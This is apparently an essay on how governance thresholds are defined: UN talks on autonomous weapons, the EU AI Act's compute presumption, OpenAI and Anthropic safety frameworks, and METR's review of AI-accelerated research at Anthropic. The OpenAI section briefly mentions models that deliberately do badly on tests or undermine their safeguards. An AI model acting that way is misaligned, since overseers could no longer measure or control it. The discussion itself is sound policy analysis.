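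Much of the argument was about the word "lethal" in "lethal autonomous weapons systems". According to *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), a report for a disarmament campaign, the United States, Russia, China and others want to keep the word, while countries including Brazil and Switzerland want to drop it. The critics point out that the law of war doesn't classify weapons by whether they kill, and that a machine that wounds people or destroys houses raises the same questions. The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, kept the word but added that a weapon still counts if someone uses it without killing anybody.

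The delegates also disagreed about whether an autonomous weapon must "identify" its targets as well as select and attack them. Some used the word to mean deciding what kind of thing to attack, and others used it to mean recognising an object that fits a description supplied in advance. If a soldier orders a drone to find and destroy tanks of a certain model, the drone identifies its targets only in the second sense, so a definition that required the first sense would not cover it.

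The December draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon can still meet the definition if a person set the parameters of the target. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called a later draft of the definition workable and urged governments not to narrow it.

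By then the main dispute was about an exception for weapons sent against targets that a person has already chosen. The transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records delegates debating whether to write "specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". The word order could determine whether a person or the weapon chooses each target. A commander who picks out twelve tanks beside a bridge has chosen each of them, but if she sends the weapon after "the tanks in this valley", the weapon may decide which objects are tanks. Bangladesh's delegate feared that "specific group" would allow this.

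Ireland's delegate also pointed out that the commander's original judgement becomes less reliable the longer a weapon searches, since a different vehicle, such as a bus, may be beside the bridge by evening. Ireland still thought it futile to seek a watertight definition before negotiations began.

The chair settled some of these questions by stating how the group understood its text. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that a group of targets falls under the exception only if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined it themselves, as with a particular formation. He also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on its purpose or primary function. This closes a loophole, because a government can easily declare that a weapon's main purpose is harmless. Similarly, a 1996 protocol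 defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" for people to set off, but the 1997 treaty that banned such mines left out "primarily".

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries accepted the text in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticizes Russia, the United States and others for weakening it beforehand, in part by removing references to predictability and reliability. But the text still included a definition, and by then 76 countries supported negotiating a binding treaty.

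The treaty's members met again in November but did not begin those negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that they agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the decision uses "develop". The decision leaves open whether any rules will be binding.

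The lack of a definition had certainly taken up time. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) listed it among the main disagreements, and Varella suspected that some governments were prolonging the debate to prevent negotiations. But events in 2026 suggest that the definition was not the main obstacle. Russia accepted the definition in September, then said days later that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia and the United States hold that existing law is enough (bdnews24, 2026), and a better definition would not answer that objection. Decisions under the convention also require consensus, so a single country can block a treaty that most of the others want.

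Governments may have found it easier to agree on a definition because it did not yet commit them to anything. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and could change later. If a ban depends on the definition, the same governments could renegotiate any part of it.

### An exact trigger for a vague risk

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose a "systemic risk". Roughly, this is a risk that comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities", can spread widely, and significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

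A developer could argue for years about whether a model fits this description. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. For a standard language model, engineers can estimate this number as

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is above it. The developer can do this calculation before training begins.

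The number of operations is only a stand-in for danger, as "in orbit" was. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a later model could be more dangerous and still fall below the threshold. To allow for this, the Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold, lets a developer argue that a model above it lacks the relevant capabilities, and lets the Commission change the number. Everyone can rely on the calculation in easy cases, and officials need the vague definition only for hard ones. This is better than using either alone, provided the officials know enough about AI to judge the hard cases.

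The comparison with "the most advanced models" is more doubtful. It never goes out of date, but it measures a model's rank rather than the harm it can do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, when it may be far behind the best models. The EU's 2025 code of practice is more direct, listing four risks for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

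### Naming dangerous abilities

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for a similar change. They wanted policymakers to drop the term "AGI" and instead name the abilities that make a system dangerous, such as skill at hacking or engineering viruses. A system could have one of these abilities long before it could do most human work, so a government that waited for AGI might act too late. Hendrycks led the work on a definition of AGI later that year, but he offered it to measure progress rather than to decide when to restrict a model.

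The use of "superintelligence" in *Superintelligence Strategy* is harder to defend. The paper defines it as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under its plan, governments would deter one another from racing towards superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival projects. This only works if rivals know what would provoke an attack. A vague threshold makes it more likely that a government will bomb a data centre that was only training a better chatbot. A supporter of the plan could reply that nuclear powers rarely say exactly what would make them retaliate, since a clear line invites an opponent to go right up to it.

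AI developers have mostly chosen named abilities for their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The company tracks a capability in this way if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure it.
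- The harm could be severe, which the company takes to mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The risk is new compared with what people could already do in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Other worries go on a list for further research and have no thresholds. They include models that deliberately do badly on tests or undermine the safeguards around them.

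Requiring that a risk be measurable is reasonable for a rule, since nobody can enforce a threshold without a way to test it. But a model that hides its abilities is dangerous partly because people can't measure them, so a risk like this may stay on the research list longer than its seriousness justifies. The company's safety staff can still act on it, though the framework doesn't specify in advance when they must.

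*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all the developers failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to name a level of capability at which they would stop development.

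These scores grade written policies, so a company could score well and still ignore its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, also thinks critics put too much weight on rigour. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases with known faults and then improves. He suggests asking how often companies revise their policies and whether they eventually resolve the open questions.

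That defence works only if the revisions make the rules clearer or stronger. Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released its first model under third-level protections in May 2025 without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a later version of the policy had replaced that promise and that it had defined the fourth level's capability thresholds. In February 2026 the company also dropped its pledge to stop training if a model passed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were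 "blazing ahead", a concern that a sharper threshold would not have addressed.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

One threshold in Anthropic's policy is "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI itself. If each model helps to build the next one sooner, the company has less and less time to check that each one is safe. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

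In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger from automated research was still low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought too small and coarse to show much. METR also noted that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

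The second criticism was a good one. In August the company judged that its models had not reached the threshold, and it invited METR to investigate. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still directed the research and that most of the speed-up came from their use of AI as an assistant. That speed-up would not have met a threshold that required AI to replace the researchers.

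METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The rate of improvement on a combined benchmark score had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the report, wrote that the threshold "has already been crossed", as thezvi reports. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. In the statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

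Better measurements would not fully settle the question, because "two years of progress in one" has more than one acceptable reading. It could mean progress from all causes or only the part that AI contributes. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the overall rate has doubled and the causes simply add up, AI alone has raised it by a factor of

$$1 + 0.8 \times (2 - 1) = 1.8,$$

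which is just short of the line.

The answer also depends on which years count as normal. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy used the average rate of progress from early 2018 to early 2024 as its baseline. It measured progress by effective training compute, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently it is used. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would mean growth of about $35^2$, or roughly a thousandfold. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a later period, when the whole field may already have been moving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which first appeared in late 2024.

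| Reading of "two years of progress in one" | Speed-up on METR's central estimate | Past the line? |
|---|---|---|
| All causes, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | Borderline |
| AI's contribution only, same period | About 1.8 times | Not quite |
| All causes, compared with a slower earlier period | More than 2 times | Yes |

Cotra's conclusion is therefore true on some readings and false on others. But acting as if she is right better fits the purpose of the threshold, because Anthropic meant to have its precautions ready by the time it got there. A company that waits until it has reached the threshold on every reading will be late on most of them. If it acts a few months too soon, it will have bought security it was planning to buy anyway.

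Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. That is a fair concern, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. Regulators could examine the full evidence in private if a law allowed it.

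### Must a threshold mark a sudden change?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AGI as a threshold. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of capability will have sudden effects on the world, because an ability changes little until people build products around it, learn to use them and reorganise their work, which can take decades. The first test of the atomic bomb showed beyond doubt that it worked, but they see no comparable event from which a government could know that AGI had arrived.

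Their argument is strong for the economy as a whole, because hospitals and schools will not reorganise in the week a better model comes out. It is weaker for harms that don't depend on widespread adoption. HAWK's designers withdrew their signature scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack on it, and a criminal who finds a flaw in a bank's software doesn't have to wait for the banking industry to change. AI research is another exception, because a company that builds a better research assistant can start using it immediately.

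METR's findings give some support to both sides. Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up within a year, which is fast by the standards of most technologies. But nobody could identify the day it happened, and people with access to the company's data still disagreed about whether it had crossed the threshold.

A threshold can be useful even if nothing sudden happens there. Drivers don't suddenly become dangerous at 0.08% blood alcohol, and some are dangerous well below it, but the legal limit gives drivers a point at which to stop drinking and lets the police act without arguing about what "drunk" means. Many countries set a lower limit for bus drivers, who can hurt more people. An AI developer could likewise require more monitoring at a modest level of acceleration and a pause at a much higher one, without claiming that the danger begins at either.
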